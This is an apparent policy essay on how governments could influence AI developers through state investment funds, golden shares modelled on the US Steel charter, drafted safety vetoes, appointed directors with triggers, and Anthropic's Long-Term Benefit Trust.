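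The memo is good evidence that the worry was real, because a chief executive who is raising money has a strong reason to play it down. It doesn't show that any fund used such power, since Amodei wrote it before QIA or MGX joined any of Anthropic's funding rounds. The safeguard depends on executives refusing when refusal would hurt the company most. A published cap on the share of each round that state funds could supply would have been a firmer safeguard.

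Amodei also complained of a "race to the bottom", in which companies gain an advantage by forming closer ties with the Middle East. A developer that refuses Gulf money may fall behind competitors that accept it. Anthropic, for instance, turned down Saudi investment, and Humain later invested in xAI. A rule covering every developer would remove this disadvantage, but Amodei thought Anthropic could not escape the problem on its own.

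State investors can also influence a developer through its data centres. Kurko recounts that a UAE state-owned investor backed OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project in January 2025. A developer that relies on such financing has another reason to avoid a dispute with the investor. If the data centre is in the investor's own country, the government controls the permits and can send officials into the building, which could affect the security of model weights stored there. The government would have these powers even if it owned no shares. Similarly, Amazon has no votes or board seat at Anthropic but supplies a large part of its computing power.

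Access to customers can work similarly, because a government can decide whether its ministries and state-owned companies buy a developer's models, and sometimes whether anyone in the country may use them. Singapore and Qatar are small markets, so access to them is probably a minor consideration for a company that took in $16.3 billion in revenue in half a year.

### Whether any fund has changed a safety decision

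There is no documented case of a state fund changing an AI developer's decision to train, release, restrict, secure or pause a model. The closest case is Anthropic's decision to accept Gulf money, but that was a fundraising decision, and Amodei attributed it to the need for capital, not to a request from a fund.

The lack of a documented case is fairly weak evidence that this kind of influence doesn't occur, because it would rarely leave a record. The Commerce Department's call to Intel became public only through a shareholder's lawsuit. If an executive delays a security measure to avoid upsetting an investor, the two may never have discussed it.

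Anthropic's finances give reason to doubt that any one state fund has had much power over it. Singapore's GIC helped lead two of the three rounds from September 2025 to May 2026, but its reported $4.5 billion is only about 4 percent of the $108 billion they raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, notes that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could have lost any single state investor without running short of cash.

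Anthropic's stock market listing has weakened the funds' position further. The company went public on November 19, 2026 and raised more than $107 billion in total, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is about as much as Amodei's lower estimate of the capital available in the whole Middle East. About $26 billion of the total came from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, in which no state fund took part, according to *Anthropic blows past $2tn in Nasdaq debut, tops SpaceX's June listing* (2026). State funds could still buy shares in the public offering, as could many other investors.

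Anthropic may need outside money again, since thezvi estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. It can now sell more shares to the public, and Amodei has said he would like to borrow too, so it no longer has to rely on a private round led by a few large funds.

OpenAI has not yet listed and is probably more exposed than Anthropic. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI is seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new investment and may list in 2027. How exposed it is depends on its finances. The hosts of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast disagree about these in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Patterson says the company has plenty of access to capital. Mallaby thinks it is in financial trouble and claims that it had actually raised only about a third of the $122 billion it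 announced in its last round. If Mallaby is right, a fund such as MGX would be harder to replace at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

### Home governments and foreign ones

Most state funds that own shares in AI companies belong to foreign governments, which have little legal power over the developers. Singapore owns part of Anthropic through two funds, but it cannot order the company to delay a release in the United States. It could restrict the model in Singapore, but it wouldn't need shares to do that. The European Union has more power as a foreign regulator because its market is larger, although it appears to have no public fund among Anthropic's main investors.

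A home government can already pass laws, inspect companies, prosecute them and buy their products, so shares add little to its powers. France is a more complicated case because the European Commission, not the French government, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Bpifrance's stake in Mistral therefore gives the French state a connection to the company that is separate from the Commission, Mistral's main AI regulator.

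Ownership may also make a home government less willing to use its powers. Kalash warns that a state with a stake in an AI company may hesitate to investigate it or make it liable for harm. He recommends that a separate public fund hold any such stake, rather than the ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and it would either avoid board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial mandate. Safety rules would come from general laws enforced by independent regulators.

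This design would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the government would still lose money if a safety rule lowered the share price. The government would also give up using its shares directly as a lever over safety. Kalash would instead attach conditions to public money and computing power, such as requiring companies to deposit safety documentation with a third party. India could impose that condition on Sarvam in return for computing power, whether or not it takes a stake.

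## Golden shares and the vetoes they carry

British golden shares mostly controlled who could own a privatised company. The US government's golden share in US Steel, which dates from June 2025, also covers factories, prices and wages, so it is a more useful model for a veto over an AI company's releases.

### What the British shares protected

In December 1987 the British government held golden shares, which it called special shares, in twelve privatised companies. Hansard's *Golden Shares* (1987), part of the official record of Parliament, lists them, including the oil producer Britoil, the aircraft maker British Aerospace and the engine maker Rolls-Royce. By November 1998 the government had issued 51 such shares and still held 20, according to Hansard (1998). Most of the temporary ones had expired, but those in British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce had no time limit.

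A minister described the usual terms of a British golden share in Hansard (1996). The government could redeem the share at any time for its face value, normally £1. No person or group acting together could hold more than 15 percent of the company, and the board could remove the voting rights from any holding above that limit. These terms could not be changed without the government's written consent. Some golden shares, mainly in defence companies, had further terms on the nationality of chief executives and directors, the sale of important assets, and total foreign ownership. The share carried no vote at general meetings and no power over day-to-day business. It protected British ownership and, in defence, kept British people in charge of the main assets.

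The cap on shareholdings seems to have kept buyers away. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that within two years after the special shares in Britain's electricity companies expired, buyers had acquired all but one of the twelve regional companies. Shareholders received substantial premiums, which suggests that the caps had been costing them money. The evidence comes from Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies*, a 2005 study for the European Commission, which cautions that direct evidence on the effects of special rights is limited.

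A special share did not guarantee a company's independence, because the government could choose not to enforce it. BP bought Britoil in 1988 even though the government still held a special share in the company. Ministers deliberately kept this choice open, and one told Parliament that it was "not possible to define in advance" when the government would use its rights (Hansard, 1995). According to The Independent, the shares were neglected for so long that the Treasury at first had trouble recalling how many it owned.

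A golden share on British terms would help a government keep an AI company out of foreign hands, but it would not affect the company's releases. Compliance with the 15 percent cap was also easier to check than compliance with a safety veto would be, because anyone with the share register could see whether a shareholder had crossed the cap.

### The US Steel charter

The Japanese company Nippon Steel accepted the golden share to get President Trump's approval for its purchase of US Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase in January 2025 after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that examines foreign takeovers for security risks. *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* calls the share the US government's first golden share. *Following De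 Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025), by the law firm Cravath, cites press reports that the holder cannot sell or transfer the share and gets no economic benefit from it. The share also carries the right to appoint a director.

The vetoes are in US Steel's charter, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the June 2025 text. US Steel needs written consent for any of these actions:

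| Action | Time limit or main exception |
|---|---|
| Change the charter | No time limit; exempt if the national security agreement provides for the change |
| Change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move its legal home abroad | No time limit |
| Reduce, waive or delay promised investment | Depends on receiving permits quickly |
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | Until June 18, 2027; temporary idling and events beyond the company's control are exempt |
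| Close, idle or sell any other production site | Until June 18, 2035; same exceptions |
| Depart from the government's recommendations on trade actions | No time limit |
| Make a significant purchase of a US business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | No time limit |
| Charge an average spot price below 85 percent of a market index over six months | No time limit |
| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government | No time limit; commercial loans and aid for research in Japan are exempt |
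| Cut employees' base salaries | Until June 18, 2030 |
| Significantly change the sourcing of steel and raw materials in the United States | Exempt if the change is meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

These terms vary a lot in strength. If the index averaged $865 a ton, close to the market price in June 2025, US Steel could not charge less than about $735 on average. An analyst told S&P Global (2025) that the company's existing contracts already made prices that low unlikely. The sourcing term is even weaker, because a company can describe almost any change of supplier as a benefit to itself. A safety veto with an exception for releases that "benefit customers" would be just as easy to avoid.

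Two of the terms let the government require action as well as block it. The charter includes an investment schedule, worth $10.8 billion between 2025 and 2028 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel's Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026), and US Steel needs consent to fall short of it. The company also needs consent to "fail to follow" the government's recommendations on trade actions, which in practice means that it has to follow them. The same drafting could help secure model weights, which an ordinary veto cannot do. An AI company's charter could set out a schedule of security work and require consent for any cut or delay, though someone would still have to check the quality of the work.

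US Steel cannot escape the vetoes through a merger, and anything it does without a required consent is void. Cravath contrasts this with ordinary CFIUS agreements, under which the government typically seeks fines or other remedies after a violation. But David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that the share is meant to accomplish much the same thing as CFIUS often does by contract.

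US Steel's charter may not contain every veto the government holds. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company would need the government's consent to move production or jobs abroad, but the charter doesn't list that right. It may be in the national security agreement, the confidential contract with the government that let the purchase proceed. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly what US Steel has promised, and they would have the same difficulty if the government's vetoes over an AI company were split between a public charter and a secret contract.

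### Who gives consent

While Donald Trump is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. At any other time it must come from the CFIUS monitoring agencies, which are the Treasury and Commerce Departments. David McCall, president of the United Steelworkers union, said that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation" (Newsio, *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel*, 2025). A former CFIUS official told S&P Global that the arrangement might make little practical difference, because the agencies ultimately report to the president.

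The charter bars Trump from designating anyone affiliated with or acting for Ancora, an investment firm that had campaigned to replace US Steel's management. This is a useful precedent for AI companies, which could insist that nobody with an interest in a competitor decide on their releases.

In a *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise the consent powers. The letter refers to a sixth version of the charter, which had replaced the fifth version from June. The delegation gives routine requests to an official with some relevant staff. Kimmitt keeps the role for as long as he works for the US government, but Trump can take it back at any time.

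The veto has no general expiry date, so US Steel must plan for presidents with different priorities. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, warns in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* that the company's strategy could change from one administration to the next, as regulators' policies do. An administration with a similar veto over an AI company might block dangerous models, and its successor might approve everything.

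### Granite City

The first dispute over the share came within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that it would stop operations there in November but keep paying them. The company planned to process its steel slabs at two other sites. It said it would keep the plant in working order and lay nobody off, according to *Trump officials blocked US Steel from stopping work at plant* (Alexander and Wingrove, 2025).

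Lutnick learned of the plan and called US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said that he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). US Steel reversed its decision on September 19 and said it would supply slabs to the plant "indefinitely" (AIST, *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown*, 2025).

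Those involved disagree about whether the government used its veto. An unnamed administration official confirmed to Alexander and Wingrove that the government had blocked the plan. Burritt later denied that Trump had vetoed it, in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* reports that when Lutnick was asked in June 2026 whether the government had exercised the share, he answered "a little bit" but also indicated that it had not needed to.

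Most likely, Lutnick threatened a veto and US Steel gave way before anyone formally used it. No published document shows that the company asked for written consent or that Trump refused it. The government didn't have to issue a refusal, because the charter barred US Steel from idling the plant without consent. US Steel could have argued that a plant with paid workers and working equipment was not idle, or that the stoppage was temporary. It withdrew the plan instead, so nobody tested the charter's wording.

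The share's influence is also hard to separate from that of the government's other powers. Burritt has called Trump's steel tariffs a "game changer" for the company, so he had good reason to avoid a fight with the government whatever the charter allowed. He says the share has not changed US Steel's strategy, according to Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026), although he accepts that closing a plant would require approval. In December 2025 the company decided to restart a blast furnace at Granite City. The veto could not have forced that decision, and Burritt attributes it to customer demand.

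Lutnick had time to act because the company had announced the shutdown about two months ahead. An AI company can give its own staff access to a new model without telling anyone outside, so a government with a similar veto might not learn of the decision until afterward. The government would also need a right to advance notice.

### A draft safety veto

A simple safety veto for an AI company might read:

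> The Company shall not release a model outside the Company without the Government's written consent if the Company's safety framework rates the model above the stated risk level.

If a golden share's veto covered models "above" High in OpenAI's framework, it would apply only to models in the more serious Critical category. A government that wanted a veto over both categories would have to write "High or above".

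Using the company's own ratings would spare the government from having to write a definition of a dangerous model into a charter, and the company's researchers would already be doing the tests. But the simple version of this approach fails in some fairly ordinary situations.

A veto that applies only to releases doesn't cover a model used only inside the company. The company could give a highly capable model to its own engineers to write code and run experiments without needing consent, even if the model could cause harm through the company's own systems or be stolen. The veto would cover this if it applied to any model the company wants to "release or use, except to test its risks or develop safeguards". The company would also have to rate each model before such use, because the veto applies only to models rated above the stated level.

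This wording would involve the government in everyday research. Managers who now decide on internal use themselves would have to wait for an official, who would need access to some of the company's most sensitive secrets. A reasonable compromise would require consent for internal use only at the highest risk level, and advance notice at the level below.

The company can avoid the veto by rating a model's risk just below the threshold that triggers it, or by rewriting its framework so that the same test results produce a lower rating. Executives can do this without being dishonest, because the evidence on a new model is often ambiguous and the veto gives them a financial reason to prefer the lower rating. US Steel's price term avoids this problem because it uses a published index that the company does not control.

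One fix is to apply the framework "as it stood on the date of this agreement, unless the Government consents to a change". That stops the company from weakening its thresholds, but it also slows improvements to the framework, which can become outdated quickly as testing methods develop. Another is to require consent if "either the Company or an independent assessor" rates the model above the level. The assessor would need early access to the model, enough computing power to test it, and funding that did not depend on pleasing the company. False alarms would also delay some safe releases. The second fix is worth these drawbacks, because without it the company alone decides whether its model needs the Government's consent.

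**Release through a licensed partner.** An AI company may license a model to a cloud provider that sells access under its own name. If licensing a new model counts as a release, the company needs the golden shareholder's consent. But if an existing contract already entitles the provider to every new model, the company can argue that the provider, which the charter does not bind, is the one releasing it.

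The veto should therefore define release as "giving anyone outside the Company access to the model or its weights, directly or through another person". It should also forbid the company from signing or renewing a licence unless the partner accepts the same restriction. Partners would probably pay less for a licence that a government could interrupt, and the company might have to renegotiate contracts it had already signed. The definition should cover modified versions too, or a partner could make small changes and call the result a different model.

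The government would need notice before a company transferred a model's weights, and enough time to ask a court to stop the transfer. The US Steel remedy would not be enough on its own. A court could treat a plant sale made without consent as void and US Steel could get the plant back, but voiding a licence would not delete the copies of a model's weights that a partner had published.

Because the draft requires the government's written consent, silence has the same effect as a refusal. An understaffed agency could delay a safe model for months without giving a reason, and a hostile administration could do so on purpose. The company would struggle to challenge the delay because there would be no decision to contest. Drafters usually fix this by providing that "consent is deemed given if the Government has not objected within 30 days", but an overworked agency could then let a dangerous model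 through by missing the deadline.

Which default is better depends on the likely losses. Let *p* be the probability that an unanswered request concerns a dangerous model, *H* the harm from releasing it, and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one. Treating silence as refusal does less expected damage if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or

*p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

If the harm would be 100 times the loss from delay, refusal is the better default whenever *p* is above about 1 percent. The veto covers only models that the company or an assessor considers risky, so refusal is probably the right default at the highest risk level. Deemed consent is easier to defend at lower levels. At every level, the draft should name an office with a permanent duty to reply, since a request addressed to one person may go unanswered when that person leaves.

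### The European limits

A European government that wanted this veto would also face limits under EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats golden shares as potential restrictions on the free movement of capital, because they can deter investors from other member states. In a 2007 case about Volkswagen, the Court held that a right can count as a restriction even if the government has never used it. The government must then show that the right serves an overriding public interest, does not discriminate, and goes no further than necessary. The European Corporate Governance Institute counts 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, and only two arrangements survived.

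France held a golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine that let the government approve or refuse large shareholdings and oppose the sale of certain assets. In 2002 the European Court of Justice accepted that France had a legitimate interest in secure oil supplies. But it ruled against France because the rules set no precise criteria, so investors could not know when the government would refuse approval.

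Britain lost a case at the European Court of Justice in May 2003 over its golden share in the airport operator BAA. The Court found that the restrictions deterred investors and that Britain had not adequately justified them. It wanted criteria set in advance, which conflicted with Britain's practice of leaving open the grounds for using special shares. Britain's shares in defence companies were probably safer from challenge. European Sources Online saw little chance that the Commission would pursue those in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor.

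Portugal lost cases in 2010 over its special rights in Portugal Telecom and the electricity company EDP. The government had said it needed the rights to protect essential services, but again it had not tied their use to specific, objective circumstances, and a general appeal to the national interest was too vague.

Belgium won its case in 2002. Its golden shares in two gas companies let a minister oppose transfers of strategic assets such as pipelines, and certain management decisions that threatened the country's energy supply. The powers covered specific decisions, the minister had to act within strict time limits, and the companies could challenge an objection in court. The companies had to notify the minister but could go ahead without prior approval unless he objected.

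The draft safety veto would pass only part of this test. Preventing a catastrophe is at least as strong a public interest as securing gas supplies, and the veto applies to one kind of decision above one risk level. But the draft sets no deadline, specifies no grounds for refusal and provides no appeal. A government could withhold consent because it disliked the chief executive or wanted to help a competitor. The US Steel charter is quite precise about which actions need consent, but it also sets no criteria for refusing it.

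Three additions would bring the draft much closer to the Belgian model:

> The Government may refuse consent only if the Company's safeguards are insufficient to prevent the severe harms named in its framework. It must decide within 30 days and give written reasons. The Company may ask a court for an urgent review, and shall not release the model during the review.

These additions would weaken the veto in some respects. Thirty days may be too short to test a new model properly, particularly if the company delivers incomplete information, so the period should begin only when the agency has the model and the test results. Some reasons for a refusal may rest on classified intelligence, which a court would have to hear in private. Judges may also have little basis for choosing between experts who disagree about a model's abilities. Even so, a government that has to explain a refusal is less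 able to use a safety veto to demand unrelated favours.

The default when the government does not respond is the hardest point to reconcile with the Belgian case. Belgium's companies could proceed if the minister did nothing, whereas a cautious AI veto would keep the most dangerous models unreleased until the government approved them. The Court has not ruled out prior approval, but it expects objective criteria that companies know in advance and a legal remedy. A government could argue that a pipeline sale is easier to reverse than the release of a model's weights, and could apply the stricter default only to models at the highest risk level.

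A government would also have to explain why it needed a golden share at all. ECGI cites research by the political scientist Benjamin Werner, who found that European governments gave up their golden shares more readily where they already had another way to protect the same interest. France could screen foreign investment in energy, and Britain had regulators for water and electricity. If a regulator can already stop a dangerous release under a general law, a court may well conclude that a special veto over one company is unnecessary.

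## The power to appoint directors, permanent or on a trigger

The right to appoint a director gives a government a seat in all board discussions, including those about decisions that nobody thought to make subject to a golden share's veto. But one director among nine or ten rarely decides a vote. The US government has appointed directors to private companies since the 1860s, mostly with disappointing results. After the 2008 financial crisis, a version that took effect only once a bank had missed its dividends did better.

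### What one director can do

A government-appointed director gets the same papers as the other directors and can question the executives about them. At an AI company, the director might ask why a model's risk rating changed between the draft test report and the final one. If the answer is poor, the director can vote against the release, have the reasons recorded in the minutes, and warn the other directors that they may be breaking the law. A recorded warning puts some pressure on them because they can't later claim that nobody told them.

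The director can't win a vote alone, however. On a board of nine, the government's director decides the outcome only when the other eight split four to four. If each of the eight independently votes for a release with probability *p*, the chance of such a split is

70*p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁴,

because there are 70 ways to choose four directors out of eight. At even odds, the government's director decides 27 percent of votes. If each of the others favours release with 80 percent probability, this falls to under 5 percent, and if the eight always vote as a bloc, it is zero. Many boards are probably close to the last case, since executives tend to settle disagreements before the meeting.

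The appointee owes the company the same duties of loyalty and care as the other directors, so they can't freely pass its secrets to the government. Delaware courts are somewhat more lenient with directors who openly represent an investor. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court wrote that such an investor is generally entitled to the same information as its director. A government could claim the same treatment, but an AI company would worry about its trade secrets reaching agencies that also deal with its competitors. The charter should therefore specify what the director may share. For example, it could let the director report evidence of severe danger to one named office but require them to keep prices and product plans confidential.

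### Government directors in American companies

The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 let the president appoint two directors of the Union Pacific, which was building part of the first transcontinental railroad with federal land and loans. Two years later Congress raised the number to five, and shareholders elected the other fifteen. The government's directors could not own the company's stock, every committee had to include at least one of them, and they reported to the Secretary of the Interior.

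They still failed to prevent the Crédit Mobilier fraud. Union Pacific's insiders gave construction contracts at inflated prices to Crédit Mobilier, a company they owned, and sold its shares cheaply to members of Congress. The scandal broke in 1872, after the railroad was complete. One of the government's own directors, Congressman James Brooks, had acquired Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name, and the House censured him. A similar rule for an AI company would have to cover shares in its suppliers and cloud providers as well as shares in the company itself.

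Congress used the idea again in 1962 when it created Comsat to run satellite communications. The president appointed three of the fifteen directors, while the telephone and telegraph companies chose six and the other shareholders six. The law gave the president's directors no special duties. Herman Schwartz, a law professor, compared them with Union Pacific's government-appointed directors in a 1965 *Harvard Law Review* article, *Governmentally Appointed Directors in a Private Corporation*, and doubted that they would do much to protect the public.

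For many years the US president appointed five of the eighteen directors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The law reserved some of those seats for people from homebuilding, mortgage lending and real estate, industries that benefited when Fannie Mae grew. In 2006 the company's regulator found that executives had manipulated its accounts between 1998 and 2004, and neither the president's appointees nor the directors chosen by shareholders had stopped them. President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008.

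Three failures don't prove that government directors are useless, because scandals attract attention while a director who quietly talks a board out of a bad decision may go unnoticed. But the government's directors were outnumbered at all three companies, and at Comsat and Fannie Mae they also lacked clear instructions, which Congress could have provided fairly easily.

In November 2025 Trump gave the US Steel board seat that comes with the golden share to a serving official, David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025). Shapiro keeps the seat as long as he works for the US government. He had previously warned Intel about the consequences of refusing the government's offer.

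A serving official probably knows what the government wants and can ask colleagues for help with complicated papers. He is also less independent than an outsider, since his superiors can remove him from the board by dismissing him from his job. A lawyer is well suited to checking whether US Steel is keeping its promises, but an AI company's board would also need someone who can judge a model's safety tests. Shapiro's influence is hard to judge, because Nippon Steel owns all of US Steel's ordinary shares and the company has little duty to tell the public what its board does.

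### Worker directors in Germany

Better evidence on minority seats comes from Germany, where many companies must give workers' representatives a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. A reform ended this requirement for small stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded shortly before the reform with similar ones founded shortly after, and checks the results against limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

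The worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or on labour's share of income. This held even in companies with a lot of freedom to set pay, so national wage bargaining doesn't fully explain the result. Companies with worker directors also didn't invest less than others and, if anything, invested slightly more.

Most workers probably want their directors to win them higher pay, but directors with a third of the votes did not achieve this. A government with a third of an AI company's board should expect similar trouble delaying a release that the other directors are set on. Its directors may find it easier to win over some of the others, though, because a pay rise takes money directly from shareholders, while a delay might protect them from an expensive disaster.

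### Six missed dividends

During the 2008 crisis the US Treasury bought preferred stock in about 700 banks through its Capital Purchase Program. A bank could skip a quarterly dividend without defaulting, but once it had missed six, whether or not in a row, the Treasury could appoint two directors. The right ended when the bank had paid in full for four consecutive quarters.

*The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) examined how many payments each bank missed. The number of banks dropped sharply after five missed payments, whereas it should have declined fairly smoothly from four to seven if banks had skipped dividends only because they had no money. Many banks that had missed five payments evidently found the money for the next one, and the paper concludes that they did so to keep the Treasury's directors out. The appointment right therefore changed the behaviour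 of banks where the Treasury never used it.

The evidence on what the directors did once they arrived is weaker. *The Carrot and the Stick* (2024) reports only that appointments "were associated with improved bank performance and lower CEO pay", whereas its 2021 draft claimed that they led to better performance. The caution makes sense, because the Treasury appointed directors at only some of the banks that had missed at least six dividends, and some banks in such bad shape would have recovered anyway. The evidence that the threat of appointments influenced banks is more convincing, because it is hard to think of another reason for so many to stop at exactly five missed dividends. However, the Treasury also asked to send an observer to board meetings after the fifth missed payment, so some banks may have been reacting to that.

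The fall in chief executives' pay may help explain why bankers disliked the appointments so much, and it also made the rescue less comfortable. Pezone (2023), one of the four researchers, points out in a summary of the study that banks have less reason to build up their own capital if they expect cheap government capital in a crisis. The threat of new directors gave them a reason to build it up. A government that lends to or rescues an AI developer could attach the same threat to its help.

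Two features of the bank trigger would be hard to reproduce in a trigger for AI companies. The Treasury was owed the dividend, so it knew immediately when a bank missed a payment, and nobody could dispute it. And a bank could avoid the trigger only by paying the dividend, which was what the Treasury wanted.

### Omarova's dormant directors

The golden share that Saule Omarova has proposed for large banks would put the government's directors on the board before anything went wrong. Omarova (2017), in *Bank Governance and Systemic Stability*, presents it as a thought experiment and leaves many of the legal details open. In normal times the directors would mostly watch and listen, as the public's "eyes and ears". They would become active after a trigger that suggested a growing danger to the financial system. Omarova gives several examples:

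- the bank's capital falls
- its debts suddenly grow, or fall due much sooner than before
- its assets become much riskier
- it shows a pattern of misconduct
- lending accelerates across the whole financial system.

The last trigger could affect a bank that had done nothing unusual. After any of the triggers, the government's directors would take effective control of the board, make the bank fix the problem, and then go back to watching. Omarova acknowledges that US regulators can already take over failing banks, but she wants the government to act well before a bank is failing. A separate public body that does not regulate or supervise banks would hold the share.

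This design is faster than the Treasury's because Omarova's directors would already know the bank. After a sixth missed dividend, the Treasury had to find suitable directors, who then had to learn about the bank. An incident involving an AI model could do most of its damage within days, so a government that started looking for directors afterwards would probably be too late.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the proposal after Omarova promoted it in the *New York Times* following the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. It argues that she puts too much faith in one person's ability to recognise a bank heading for trouble. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies already try to do this, it says, and a government director would be doing the same job from a board seat. It also objects that Omarova's share could serve "any public goal", and asks who would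 choose the goal.

The first objection is strong for banks, since examiners can already inspect their books and demand changes. The Cato Institute points out that through 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had at least as much equity and liquidity as the largest and most strictly regulated banks, so a trigger based on those measures would probably have missed it. But the bank's deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and a trigger based on rapid growth could have caught that. Omarova's directors would also have had the votes to act.

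The objection is weaker for AI companies because the United States has no federal examiners with the same legal access to an AI developer's records. A government director would therefore learn things that officials otherwise might not. Cato's question about who chooses the goal applies to AI as much as to banks. Unless the charter names the harms that the government's directors are there to prevent, each administration can choose the directors' goal.

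### A trigger for an AI company

An AI trigger should be easy for outsiders to verify, and companies should avoid it by becoming safer, not by hiding things. The obvious candidates meet these tests to very different degrees:

| Trigger | Who would know first | How a company could avoid it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a set amount of computing power | The company and its cloud provider | Train a smaller model, or split up the run | Measures size, not danger |
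| A model reaches the highest risk level in the company's framework | The company's testers | Rate the model lower, or test it less | The company controls the rating |
| A model causes a serious incident | The company or the victim | Hide the incident, or dispute that it was serious | The harm has already happened |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Possibly only the thief | Improve security, or stop looking for thefts | The company may not notice for months |
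| The company misses a safety deadline | Whoever was expecting the report or the access | Meet the deadline | A company can meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model |

As a trigger, a missed deadline is the closest match to a missed dividend. A charter could require the company to give an outside assessor test results, security audits and access to new models on set dates, and activate the government's directors after three failures in two years. The assessor would notice each failure at once. This trigger would work well against a company that neglected its obligations or concealed something. It would do nothing about a company that delivered alarming results on time and then released the model anyway, so the charter would need a second trigger based on danger.

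Somebody would have to declare that the second trigger had occurred. The company has an obvious reason not to, while a president who wanted control of the company would have a reason to find an emergency. The way the government obtained its Intel shares suggests this worry is realistic. A court would be more neutral but slow. An independent assessor is probably the best choice, provided that the company can ask a court to review the finding while the appointed directors are at work.

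Even a good assessor would raise many false alarms, because very dangerous models are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous enough to justify government control, and that the assessor correctly flags 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. That makes 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 percent of alarms are real.

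A two-step trigger would limit the drawbacks. After a first finding, the government's directors could get full access to the test results and the power to delay a release by, say, two weeks. If a second assessor confirmed the danger, they would get control. The charter could do this by giving those directors one vote each in normal times and enough extra votes for a majority between them after the second finding.

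With a majority, government-appointed directors could order the company to pause a training run or tighten security, but they could also dismiss a chief executive whom the president disliked. The charter should therefore limit the extra votes to safety-critical decisions and end them after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless an assessor found that the danger continued.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

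Anthropic has already given a private outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to appoint most of its board. When the company announced the trust in 2023, it said this right would grow in stages, linked to time and to the money the company raised. The trustees choose their own successors. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis (Anthropic).

The trust's appointees first became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined it, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust still hadn't replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not, and the chief executive, Dario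 Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust therefore went months without the majority it had a right to. A government could easily leave a seat empty in the same way, especially if its nominees needed Senate approval.

The trust holds one special share in Anthropic, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no other general voting rights and no claim on profits, according to the company's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). When the company listed in November, that majority was four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It would have to persuade its directors to do that, or replace them with people who would.

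Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model (loops). This gave the trust a chance to act, through its directors, before the model left the company. Any government drafting a golden share should consider copying this right.

It is less clear how firmly the trust holds these powers. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a law paper that found a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The charter in force that autumn contained no such power, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. loops concluded that any way of ending the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

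The listing also made the founders more powerful. In the first confidential draft of the prospectus, the trust had no rival for control. A later draft added the founders' share, which carries a narrow majority of the votes on most matters and has no fixed expiry date (Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026)). A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote it. Another class of stock, for other employees, carries votes only on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

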